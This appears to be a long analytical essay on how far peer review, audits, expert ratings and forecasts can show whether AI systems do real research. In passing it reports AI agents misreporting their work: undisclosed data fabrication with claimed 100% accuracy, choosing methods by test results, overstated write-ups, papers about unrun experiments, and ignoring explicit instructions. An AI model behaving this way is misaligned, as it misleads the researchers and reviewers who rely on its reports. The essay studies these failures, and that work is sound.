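Even a careful conference makes partly random decisions. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the duplication. The supplement to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* uses the results as a benchmark for an automated reviewer and gives the counts, excluding withdrawn papers.

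| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 764 papers, or 27%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%. The more familiar figures, 23% and about 35%, also count the withdrawn papers. With either pair of figures, the committees disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance.

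Much of the agreement between the two NeurIPS 2021 committees was about which papers to reject. The second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted and 17% of those the first had rejected. It was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to accept a paper if the first had accepted it, but that was still only about an even chance.

Because peer review is noisy, weak papers are sometimes accepted, and a team that submits several is more likely to get at least one accepted. Suppose that three papers each independently have a 35% chance of acceptance. The chance that all three are rejected is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 27%, so the chance that at least one is accepted is about 73%. The team can then truthfully announce that its system has passed peer review, even though reviewers would reject most of its papers. The table gives the chance of at least one acceptance for other cases.

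| Chance for each paper | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions | 30 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 26% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 35% | 35% | 73% | 99% | Almost 100% |

These figures hold only if the decisions are independent. If a system makes the same mistake in every paper, one attentive reviewer might reject them all, and submitting more papers would help less. Submissions are cheap, though. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, estimated that a paper cost about $140 and took 15 hours, so 30 papers would cost about $4,200.

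### Unreported failures

Readers can correct for repeated attempts only if the team reports them. Suppose a selective conference accepts 30% of the papers from competent systems and 3% of those from incompetent ones. If a team announces in advance that it will submit one paper, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the system is competent by ten. If the team submits 30 papers and announces only that one got in, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.7, because a competent system would almost certainly get at least one paper accepted and an incompetent one would have a 60% chance of doing so.

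The same thing can happen across teams even if no team hides any of its results. If 20 teams each submit three papers, and each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, about five teams on average will have at least one paper accepted. If those five publish their full results and the other 15 publish nothing, readers will see a success rate of more than a third. To find the true rate, they would also need the results from the other 15 teams.

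The AI Scientist's developers disclosed more than most about how they selected papers. They agreed the number of submissions with the organisers, reported both failures and stated that they had tried no other venue. They also published how many ideas, experiments and drafts they had discarded. Intology reported a single submission to ACL, which rules out repeated attempts at that conference. But Intology chose that paper because it thought the work was worth publishing, and its announcement doesn't give the number of projects it passed over. The number of rejected drafts matters as much as the number of rejected submissions, because humans can screen out weak papers before submitting anything.

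Unreported attempts can make a result misleading even when no human edited the papers. A team that submits 30 unedited papers and reports only the one that was accepted can truthfully say that AI did everything. The acceptance shows that the system can sometimes produce an acceptable paper, which could be useful to someone who can recognise the good ones. It doesn't show that the system can do so reliably or tell its good papers from its bad ones.

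### Nonsense papers and careless venues

Conferences accepted computer-generated papers long before language models could write them. In 2005 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that assembles computer science papers by filling sentence templates with random technical terms. The papers have graphs, references and grammatical sentences, but no meaning. A conference called WMSCI accepted one that year without any reviews, so no reviewer was fooled. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 nonsense papers from their conference proceedings after the computer scientist Cyril Labbé identified them as SCIgen's work.

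SCIgen can't form a hypothesis, run an experiment or understand a sentence, so it has no research ability, yet some venues have accepted its papers. A venue that accepts almost anything passes competent and incompetent systems at nearly the same rate, so acceptance there is almost no evidence of a system's ability. The AI Scientist differs from SCIgen because it ran real experiments, and its reviewers discussed the results in some detail. But since SCIgen's papers also passed peer review, the claim that an AI-generated paper did so means little without the name of the venue and an account of how it reviewed the paper.

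### Are good venues a harder test?

One reply is that SCIgen's papers got into venues that barely reviewed submissions, and that we shouldn't judge peer review by those venues. Serious conferences and journals ask specialists to read each paper, and editors who know the reviewers' names can hold them responsible for careless reports. Reviewers who sign their reports also risk their reputations if they praise nonsense. SCIgen's papers would fail at such a venue, so Zochi's acceptance at ACL should count for much more than acceptance at a lenient workshop.

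This reply is right about the direction, but a low acceptance rate is not enough to make a venue a good test. A conference that accepted 20% of its papers by lottery would be selective, but its decisions would provide no evidence of competence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often competent work passes than incompetent work. In the selective conference example, an acceptance multiplied the odds of competence by ten, while a rejection multiplied them by 70/97, or about 0.72. Such a venue also rejects most competent papers, so a system that fails there may still be capable. At a lenient venue, a rejection can be more informative than an acceptance, and The AI Scientist had two papers below the acceptance threshold at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions.

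Reviewers at respected venues also miss faults that they could find with a quick search. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) identified about 300 papers at ACL and its sister conferences with references to work that apparently doesn't exist. The researchers compared the papers' references with a database and then searched by hand for those without a match. These 300 are a small share of the many thousands of papers at these conferences, and a false reference doesn't make the rest of a paper wrong. Suspect references were far more common at Agents4Science, where an automated check flagged at least one in about 56% of submissions.

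Errors in proofs are harder to find. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, note that reviewers for STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, rarely check every proof in full. Google offered authors an AI review before they submitted to STOC or to ICML, a machine learning conference. Among survey respondents, 11.6% of STOC authors and 35.4% of ICML authors said it had found substantive gaps in their theoretical results. Authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. Even so, many human papers evidently have serious errors when they are about to be submitted, and an AI system's errors could get through review for the same reasons.

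Reviewers also have more papers to read than they did when NeurIPS ran its experiment. Jayaram and colleagues counted 17,649 submissions to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2021 and 45,354 in 2025, and the estimate for 2026 is almost 74,000. AI now writes some of the reviews, and AI-assisted reviews tend to be lenient towards weak papers. An acceptance at one of these conferences in 2026 may therefore be weaker evidence of quality than one in 2021, even if the acceptance rate is the same.

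Conferences can respond by requiring someone to commit time or risk their reputation for each submission. From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for ACL's conferences, will guarantee a paper review only if a qualified researcher vouches that it is ready for a top conference and agrees to do reviewing work in return. Each of these researchers can vouch for at most two papers. An author can submit at most 20 papers, including at most five as first author. If each paper from an incompetent system has a 3% chance of acceptance, five submissions give the system a 14% chance of at least one acceptance, compared with 60% for 30 submissions. But requiring someone to vouch for each paper adds another human filter, so an acceptance would be weaker evidence of what the system can do unaided.

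AI tools could also make review more demanding by finding errors. Jayaram and colleagues tested their tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. It found 89.7% of the errors, while a single pass by the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55.2%. A flawed paper would be much less likely to pass review at a venue that used such a tool and had humans confirm its findings. Many errors would still be undetectable from the manuscript alone, such as the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist's paper.

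Editors can also question the people who submit a paper. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes how people who submitted suspected AI-written papers to the journal TMLR could not answer an editor's basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Intology's staff answered the ACL reviewers on Zochi's behalf, and the AI Scientist's workshop had no rebuttal stage, so neither system was questioned this way.

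## Checks of the code, data and understanding behind a paper

Reviewers who read only a finished paper miss its *process evidence*, meaning the code, data, logs and author's explanations behind it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, measured how much this evidence helps in checking research by AI scientist systems. A language model acting as auditor gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each project had hidden methodological failures. It was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript, barely better than guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the project's logs and code. These figures don't measure how well human reviewers would do.

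### Failures that a manuscript can hide

Luo and colleagues examined two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which wrote a paper that passed review at an ICLR workshop. Each system had to find a way to predict whether a row of coloured shapes satisfied a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Because they had also made all the data for the task, they could compare each system's choices with what a careful researcher would have done.

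The systems first had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test their methods. The datasets varied in difficulty but had random names. In a longer account with the same title, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) report that Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty, but when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47.1%. A reader of the finished paper might find the four datasets reasonable without knowing that the system had 16 others to choose from.

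To check whether the systems misused the test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. A sound method could then score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers. Neither system seems to have done so. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Its papers did not always disclose that it had changed the data.

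The systems chose measures of success erratically, but they did not deliberately pick the ones that made their results look best. Agent Laboratory's choices depended on the order in which the instructions listed the measures, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes substituted its own measures.

The most serious failure was in how the systems chose which experiments to pursue or report. Researchers normally choose between methods using training and validation data, and keep the test data for one final check. Both systems gave an internal scorer the test results while it was still choosing. Luo and colleagues gave each scorer five completed projects, then reversed the test results so that the project with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that project before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory,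 the share rose from 1% to 10%.

Choosing a method by its test results can make a useless method look useful. If five methods all guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no test questions, the best of them will score about 56% on average. A paper could report only that method and describe a small success without saying anything false.

### How the auditor found them

Half of the projects that Luo and colleagues gave the auditor contained a failure. The failures were the four problems above and dataset fabrication, which includes any undisclosed replacement or trimming of the data. The biased choices of dataset and of results had occurred naturally. Luo and colleagues had to plant the test-data leakage and misused measures by altering code or records, while some fabrication cases were natural and others planted. The auditor received the task description, rules for recognising the failure in question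 and the manuscript, with or without the logs and code.

The published scores imply that the auditor flagged roughly 34% of the flawed projects and 26% of the sound ones from the manuscript alone. With the logs and code, it flagged about 79% of the flawed projects and 16% of the sound ones. Its d′, a measure of how well it separates flawed projects from sound ones, rose from about 0.2 to 1.8.

The 2025 version gives results for each failure, using an older model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) as the auditor and 200 projects per failure.

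| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Choosing results after the test | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

The poor results from manuscripts are partly due to the test's design. To plant a leak, Luo and colleagues changed a project's code and then its logs to match. If the manuscript stayed the same, it contained no trace of the leak and even a perfect reader could only have guessed, so the 53.7% does not measure how carefully the model read. Some real failures also leave no trace in the manuscript, since a researcher can leak test data by accident and never know.

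The auditor also had an advantage over reviewers because its instructions described the failure it was looking for. Luo and colleagues accept that it might miss unfamiliar or deliberately concealed problems, particularly those that leave no trace in the logs. False alarms would also matter more in practice. If one project in ten had a given failure, only about 35% of the projects the auditor flagged would have it, so a flag would justify a closer look but would be a poor reason to reject a paper.

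Human auditors might do better with the same records. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared teams that assessed whether quantitative social science was reproducible. AI-assisted teams did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without AI. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on the output of AI scientist systems.

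### Running the first AI Scientist

A system's manuscripts can also contain numbers that its experiments never produced. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the first version of The AI Scientist research ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They supplied working code and two ideas, and the system added ten more. Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its coding errors. The other seven each produced a manuscript, and four manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

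One experiment tested a way to save energy when evaluating a model on several different splits of the data. It was supposed to try two, three, four and five splits, but the system's code used two throughout. The code also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison, so the new method appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues point out that the method can save energy but can't improve performance. A specialist might have suspected the result from the paper, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

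Other faults were visible in the manuscripts themselves. One described a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as an efficiency gain, although memory use had risen. Four had problems such as missing figures, repeated material or unfinished sections, and one of them contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system had also classified all twelve ideas as new, though several were well known. Beel and colleagues compared the quality of the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They thought a hurried reviewer might still fail to tell it from a human's work, but they did not test this.

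Seven manuscripts are too few for a reliable error rate, since four out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 84%. All seven used one small dataset, and the underlying model, GPT-4o from May 2024, is now very old. More recent evidence suggests the problem persists. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which AI systems failed or produced flawed work in 34.2% of 231 runs. The benchmark's tasks were built around dilemmas about research integrity, so the rate for ordinary research could be much lower.

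Liu, Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still gave a score high enough for acceptance. A reviewer with access to the logs could have seen that the agents had run no experiments.

### Searches for copied ideas

Even a paper with sound experiments may present somebody else's idea as new. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals about language processing, four proposals that an earlier study had published as examples, and ten papers that the developers of the first AI Scientist had chosen to demonstrate it. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely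 original) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers.

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and asked the researchers who wrote the apparent sources to check these cases. The researchers confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Another six cases, which bring the total to 36%, rest on the experts' judgement alone because Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors. The confirmed cases included three of The AI Scientist's ten papers and two of the four example proposals.

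One of the example proposals described a "resonance graph" for measuring how uncertain a language model is about its answers. The graph corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper, and the other steps of the method matched as well. Experts in the earlier study, who had no instruction to look for a source, had rated the proposal's novelty without noticing the match. The systems' own plagiarism checks had passed every document that later scored 5.

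The instruction to assume copying probably made the experts too suspicious. The published counts imply that source authors responded to 18 of the experts' accusations and lowered the score below 4 in six of them. Source authors may also have been biased, since people are flattered to find their own ideas in someone else's proposal. More importantly, the experts did not check any human proposals for copying in the same way. The study shows that some AI-generated research only looks new, but not that AI systems copy more than people do.

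Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic checks on papers that GPT-4o had deliberately reworded. Given both the original and the copy, GPT-4o recognised the copying 89% of the time. When it had to find the original with a search engine, the figure fell to 68.5%, so the difficulty is mostly in finding the right paper to compare. A simple program that counted words could tell the titles of AI proposals from those of human papers with 94.2% accuracy, but judging whether a proposal's idea was new took a specialist who knew the literature.

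### Carrying out the ideas

Experts can also misjudge an idea by assuming that it will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas from the same earlier study, in which experts had rated proposals by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than proposals by human researchers. Each researcher chose preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea within them, without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about the results. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then read the papers and code.

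The table gives average scores out of 10 for the proposals and for the finished projects. The last column is the fall in the AI score minus the fall in the human score.

| Measure | Human, proposal | Human, finished | AI, proposal | AI, finished | Extra fall for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.0 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.8 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.8 |
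| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.3 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and finished behind on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, but the final gap was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. Si and colleagues do find significant differences on most measures when they count all 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead, not that they turned out worse than the human ideas.

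The comments suggest that this happened because reviewers of the proposals often assumed when scoring that the experiments would succeed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely improved on a simple alternative, or that nobody had compared it with the standard ones. For six AI ideas, the researchers had also replaced an impractical plan to recruit human evaluators with automatic scoring, which made the projects less convincing. Leaving those six out did not change the result.

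The result calls for some caution, partly because people spent an average of 94 hours carrying out AI ideas and 113 hours on human ones, although reviewers rated the code as equal in quality. All the ideas also concerned ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old. The result still matters for trials in which experts rate proposals. The physicists who gave AI and human research plans almost identical scores were judging plans that nobody had carried out, and their ratings might have changed once there were results.

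### Asking for explanations

A correct result can rest on wrong reasoning. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports 28 attempts by AI agents, working in a computer simulation, to rediscover a known quantity that physicists use to identify particles. In four of 20 attempts with the main model, and four of eight with two other models, the agent reached a result that looked right, but the explanation behind it failed when conditions changed. A judge who checked only the answer would have counted these eight attempts as successes. To find the error, the judge would have to ask how the agent reached its answer and test that explanation on a new case.

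Editors can put similar questions to the people who submit papers. Nihar Shah, one of the three researchers behind the audit of AI scientist systems, ran the TMLR interviews as a trial in 2026, and some authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers. According to the journal's post about the trial, he offered authors interviews about ten papers that were due for desk rejection (rejection by an editor without a full review) and held interviews about seven of them.

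The interviews show that some people submit papers they do not understand, and that a short conversation can reveal it. Relying on AI to do the work is an obvious explanation for poor answers, but an author may also have left a section to a colleague, or struggled with nerves or with speaking English. The trial can't show how common the problem is, because it covered seven papers that were already heading for rejection, and Shah did not put the same questions to authors of papers the journal was going to review.

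The choice of papers could have made poor answers more likely. *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) explains that an editor who can't understand a paper after 10 to 15 minutes will desk-reject it, and that many papers written by language models fail this way because their paragraphs don't form a coherent scientific account. Reiter adds that TMLR has recently put much more emphasis on clear writing. If editors had picked Shah's ten papers for being confusing, the papers' authors would have been unusually likely to be confused too.

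We can learn even less about AI systems from the interviews, because Shah questioned the humans. Someone may be unable to explain a good derivation that a chatbot wrote for them and could explain in detail. A well-prepared author can also defend a paper whose AI-written analysis is wrong. A judge would have to question the system itself to learn what it understands, as in the test that Feigenbaum proposed in 2003.

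### Giving AI systems a research problem

The most direct way to measure research ability is to give a system an open problem and have people who know the answer assess its work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call this a *shadow evaluation*. They give an AI agent the central question of a strong unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't have read the paper in training, and the graders know the problem as well as anyone. This method also avoids relying on conference reviewers, whom Kirgis and colleagues consider overstretched and inconsistent.

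Their first two evaluations, published in July 2026, used papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to use AI tools to review their work and how long the paper should be.

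These faults are much more relevant to research ability than the style of the finished paper. An agent that settles for an easy version of the question on the first day can still write a fluent paper about it, and a reader who doesn't know the original question might not notice anything missing.

However, two evaluations are too few to establish how often agents fail, since two rejections out of two are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 78%. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Nobody gave the same questions to human researchers outside the original teams, so it is unclear how often the authors would have accepted another researcher's attempt.

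In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI instead used a numerical standard. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite running experiments that cost thousands of dollars.

Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. A specialist who read only the write-ups would therefore have overestimated the models' research ability, even knowing that an AI had written them. Epoch AI avoided this by measuring how well the methods worked. As with the shadow evaluations, though, a single research problem is a narrow basis for judging research in general.

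### The case for newer models

Newer models may well do better. Epoch AI also tried two of them on its problem, and both got closer to the human method, though neither fully matched it. Both models already had information about the method, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better research rather than recalling the answer.

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete is growing quickly. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites METR's estimates of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The figure was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Just over three more doublings would bring it to the 103 hours that Si and colleagues' participants spent on a short paper. But a research project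 differs from these tasks in more than length. Clark published these figures in May 2026, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI described later that year still fell short.

AI systems already surpass human experts at some parts of research where progress is easy to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an AI method that improved a small program used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, making it more than 15% better than the best human versions. The expert engineers who had set the task examined the result and called it "legit", adding that its strategy resembled that of the best humans but was better executed. They could run and time the program, so they didn't have to judge it by how it looked. The agents in the shadow evaluations struggled instead with deciding what to attempt and when to change course.

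Testing whether newer models have overcome this will require a steady supply of new problems. Once researchers publish a method, later models may learn it in training, as happened with Epoch AI's method. Shadow evaluations avoid this by using unpublished work, but each needs a team willing to share its question early and grade someone else's answer. They would be more informative if a few outside researchers also attempted the question and the team graded every attempt without knowing which came from an AI.

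## How discrimination and acceptance results enter forecasts

Some forecasters have calculated how much computing power a model would need before experts could no longer tell its papers from human-written ones. Others extend a trend in reviewers' scores, or ask when an AI-written paper will appear at a leading venue. Each method uses judges' verdicts to predict a date, so misinterpreting those verdicts makes the predicted date wrong.

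### From reading length to a year

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), Barnett's central estimate was that training transformative AI with 2022 algorithms would take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP, with 10^40 as a reasonable upper limit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For comparison, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Barnett thought his framework would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he expected existing forecasting models to be even worse.

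He arrived at the range using a chart that plots training compute against k-performance, with a separate line for each slowdown factor. The reader first estimates the length of text over which Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, could reason coherently about 90% of the time. Someone who answers "a tweet but not a short blog post" should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50, and follow the matching line up to the length of a scientific manuscript. This method uses the reader's impression of the model instead of measuring how well judges can tell its text from human writing. The two approaches can give different results because a text can be coherent and still obviously AI-written.

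The wide range follows from the scaling law. When developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, the KL divergence falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the compute and α and β are the exponents for model size and data. DeepMind's values of 0.34 and 0.28 give an exponent of about −0.154, so reducing the divergence to a tenth takes about 10^6.5 times as much compute. The divergence that a model can get away with is proportional to the slowdown and inversely proportional to the required length. Therefore

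required compute ∝ (required length / slowdown)^6.5

The table applies this to the estimates from Epoch AI's staff, at 90% confidence. The low and high values are the 15th and 85th percentiles that Barnett and Besiroglu used.

| Required length, in tokens | Slowdown | Training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 (median) | 53 (median) | About 10^35 |
| 21,000 | 10 | About 10^40 |
| 21,000 | 290 | About 10^30 |
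| 3,100 | 53 | About 10^30 |
| 142,000 | 53 | About 10^40 |
| 5,600 (one average paper) | 53 | About 10^31 |

Uncertainty about either input alone therefore covers about ten orders of magnitude.

Convergence Analysis tested how much changing the same inputs moves the date in Epoch AI's interactive model, which adds projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The model's median year for transformative AI was 2033 at the time. Changing the range for the slowdown from about 7–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and a range of 2–5 moved it to 2076. Multiplying the required length by ten moved it to 2057.

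Training judges to be better thus moves the forecast date later, even though it doesn't change the AI system. The slowdown can be defended as an allowance for differences too slight to affect a paper's value, such as punctuation. But judges may also overlook invented data, and the formula makes no distinction between the two.

The other inputs also affect the forecast. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the interactive model five times with its original default inputs, and its median date for transformative AI averaged 2036. They then replaced the figures for spending and algorithmic progress with estimates from a 2022 forecasting tournament, leaving the slowdown and required length unchanged. The median became 2052 with the experts' estimates and 2065 with those of superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. With the superforecasters' inputs, the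 model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly.

The model's page now gives a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. Epoch AI lists changes to the estimates of spending and algorithmic progress, and an adjustment that lowers a compute requirement of 10^35 FLOP to about 10^32 because the requirement is an upper bound. Barnett also centred his own estimate at about 10^32 FLOP in a later discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI lists no change to the slowdown or required length, so the earlier date does not come from new evidence about judges.

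Nobody appears to have run the word-by-word experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for measuring the slowdown. On its page, Epoch AI still calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. The experiment would help, but a result accurate to within a factor of two either way would still leave the required compute uncertain by about four orders of magnitude. The result would also apply only to judges prepared similarly to those tested.

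Even a precise estimate of the slowdown would not settle whether fluent papers amount to research. Readers of Barnett's post objected that most science requires observing the world, and that a short equation may take far more thought than its length suggests. Barnett agreed that science takes more than thinking well, and called it questionable to assume that reliable reasoning would lead to transformative AI.

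### Extending a line of review scores

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* bases its forecast on judged quality instead. Its system, The AI Scientist, wrote papers using successive language models, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5, and an AI reviewer built by the same team scored them. Scores rose with the models' release dates, which accounted for about half of the variation (R² = 0.517 for a straight-line fit). The study concludes that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable as models improve.

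The Automated Reviewer uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of each paper under the NeurIPS guidelines, then combines them into one decision. The team compared its decisions with ICLR's for papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini could have seen in training, and for papers from 2025, which it could not have seen. The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer classified correctly. The table also shows how well one human committee's decisions matched another's in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment. Here d′ measures how well a reviewer separates accepted papers from rejected ones.

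| Reviewer | Accepted papers it accepted | Rejected papers it accepted | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 83% | 45% | 69% | 1.1 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 83% | 52% | 66% | 0.9 |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% | 0.9 |

On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer separated good papers from bad about as well as the human committee did, but it was far more lenient. It accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected (a false-positive rate of 52%). If only 5% of a system's papers deserved acceptance, about 92% of the papers the reviewer accepted would be undeserving. The team acknowledges that the comparison with humans is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

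A lenient reviewer that gave every paper an extra point would raise the whole trend line without making it steeper, so the line would reach the acceptance threshold too early. The slope depends on whether the reviewer's scores track quality among AI-written papers, but the team validated those scores on conference submissions, most of which humans had written.

A feature that indicates quality in human papers may stop doing so when AI can easily add it. Suppose that 80% of sound human papers and 30% of unsound ones include a full set of ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. Seeing ablations then multiplies the odds that a human paper is sound by about 2.7. If an AI system includes convincing-looking ablations in 95% of both its sound and its unsound papers, they provide no evidence of soundness. A reviewer that still rewards them will give newer systems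 higher scores just for learning to include them.

Selecting papers by their scores has a similar effect. Suppose quality and reviewer error contribute equally to the variation in scores, each with a standard deviation of one point. A team that generates 20 papers and keeps the highest-scoring one raises its expected score by about 2.6 points, but its expected quality by only 1.3. The rest comes from reviewer errors that favour the paper. If the team then trains its system to produce more papers like the winner, the system may learn to exploit those errors.

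Developers already use feedback of this kind. Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* describes systems that include mock reviews and have produced papers accepted at reputable conferences. The mix of submissions is also changing. NeurIPS found that 273 of the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track (28.2%) received the maximum AI score from Pangram's detector. The detector gives that score when it finds AI text in every section it examines, even if AI didn't write every word.

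None of this shows how much of the trend in The AI Scientist's scores is drift. To find out, researchers could keep a set of AI papers from each year whose results independent teams had tried to reproduce, and test how well the reviewer identifies the papers whose results were reproduced. If it became worse at this over the years, part of the rise in its scores would not reflect better research.

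### Published papers as milestones

Surveys and forecasting sites often use a paper as a milestone because it is a concrete event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about when various tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year, even if the lab chose not to. Respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The paper plots writing a machine learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) on the longer of its two time scales.

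One task in the survey was a discrimination test in which AI would have to write new songs indistinguishable from real ones by artists such as Taylor Swift. The survey's dates should be treated with caution because the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Respondents asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task gave dates about 17 years away. Those asked for the probability of this happening by fixed years gave answers that implied a date about 34 years away.

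Prediction sites avoid some of this vagueness by using events that anyone can verify, but many of those events depend on rules about authorship. Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* covers NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR up to the end of 2027, and 118 forecasters put the chance at 63%. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) resolved to "No" because no paper at these conferences listed an AI as an author before 2026.

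That outcome is almost no evidence about research ability, because whether a paper counted depended on its listed authors and the conference that accepted it, not on its quality or whether an AI wrote it. An excellent paper written by an AI would not have counted if it listed only human authors. The 48 papers accepted at Agents4Science in 2025 all had AI first authors, but they did not count because that conference did not qualify.

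Other questions are about whether an AI wrote the paper, regardless of who is listed as the author. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* is about publication in one of the top 50 journals in the Scimago ranking. Its 23 forecasters gave a median of November 2027, with the middle half of the distribution running from August 2026 to May 2030. An earlier copy of the question, opened in July 2022, had a median of September 2028. "AI-written" could cover anything from drafting the text to doing the whole study, so an early paper that qualifies might be one where the AI did only the writing.

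The question closest to a discrimination test is Metaculus' *First curated AI-written LessWrong post*. Editors of the forum LessWrong promote selected posts by "curating" them, and a post counts only if its AI authorship had not been revealed when it was curated. The median estimate was September 2025. The question resolves only if someone later reveals that an AI wrote the post, so a post whose AI authorship is never disclosed would not be counted.

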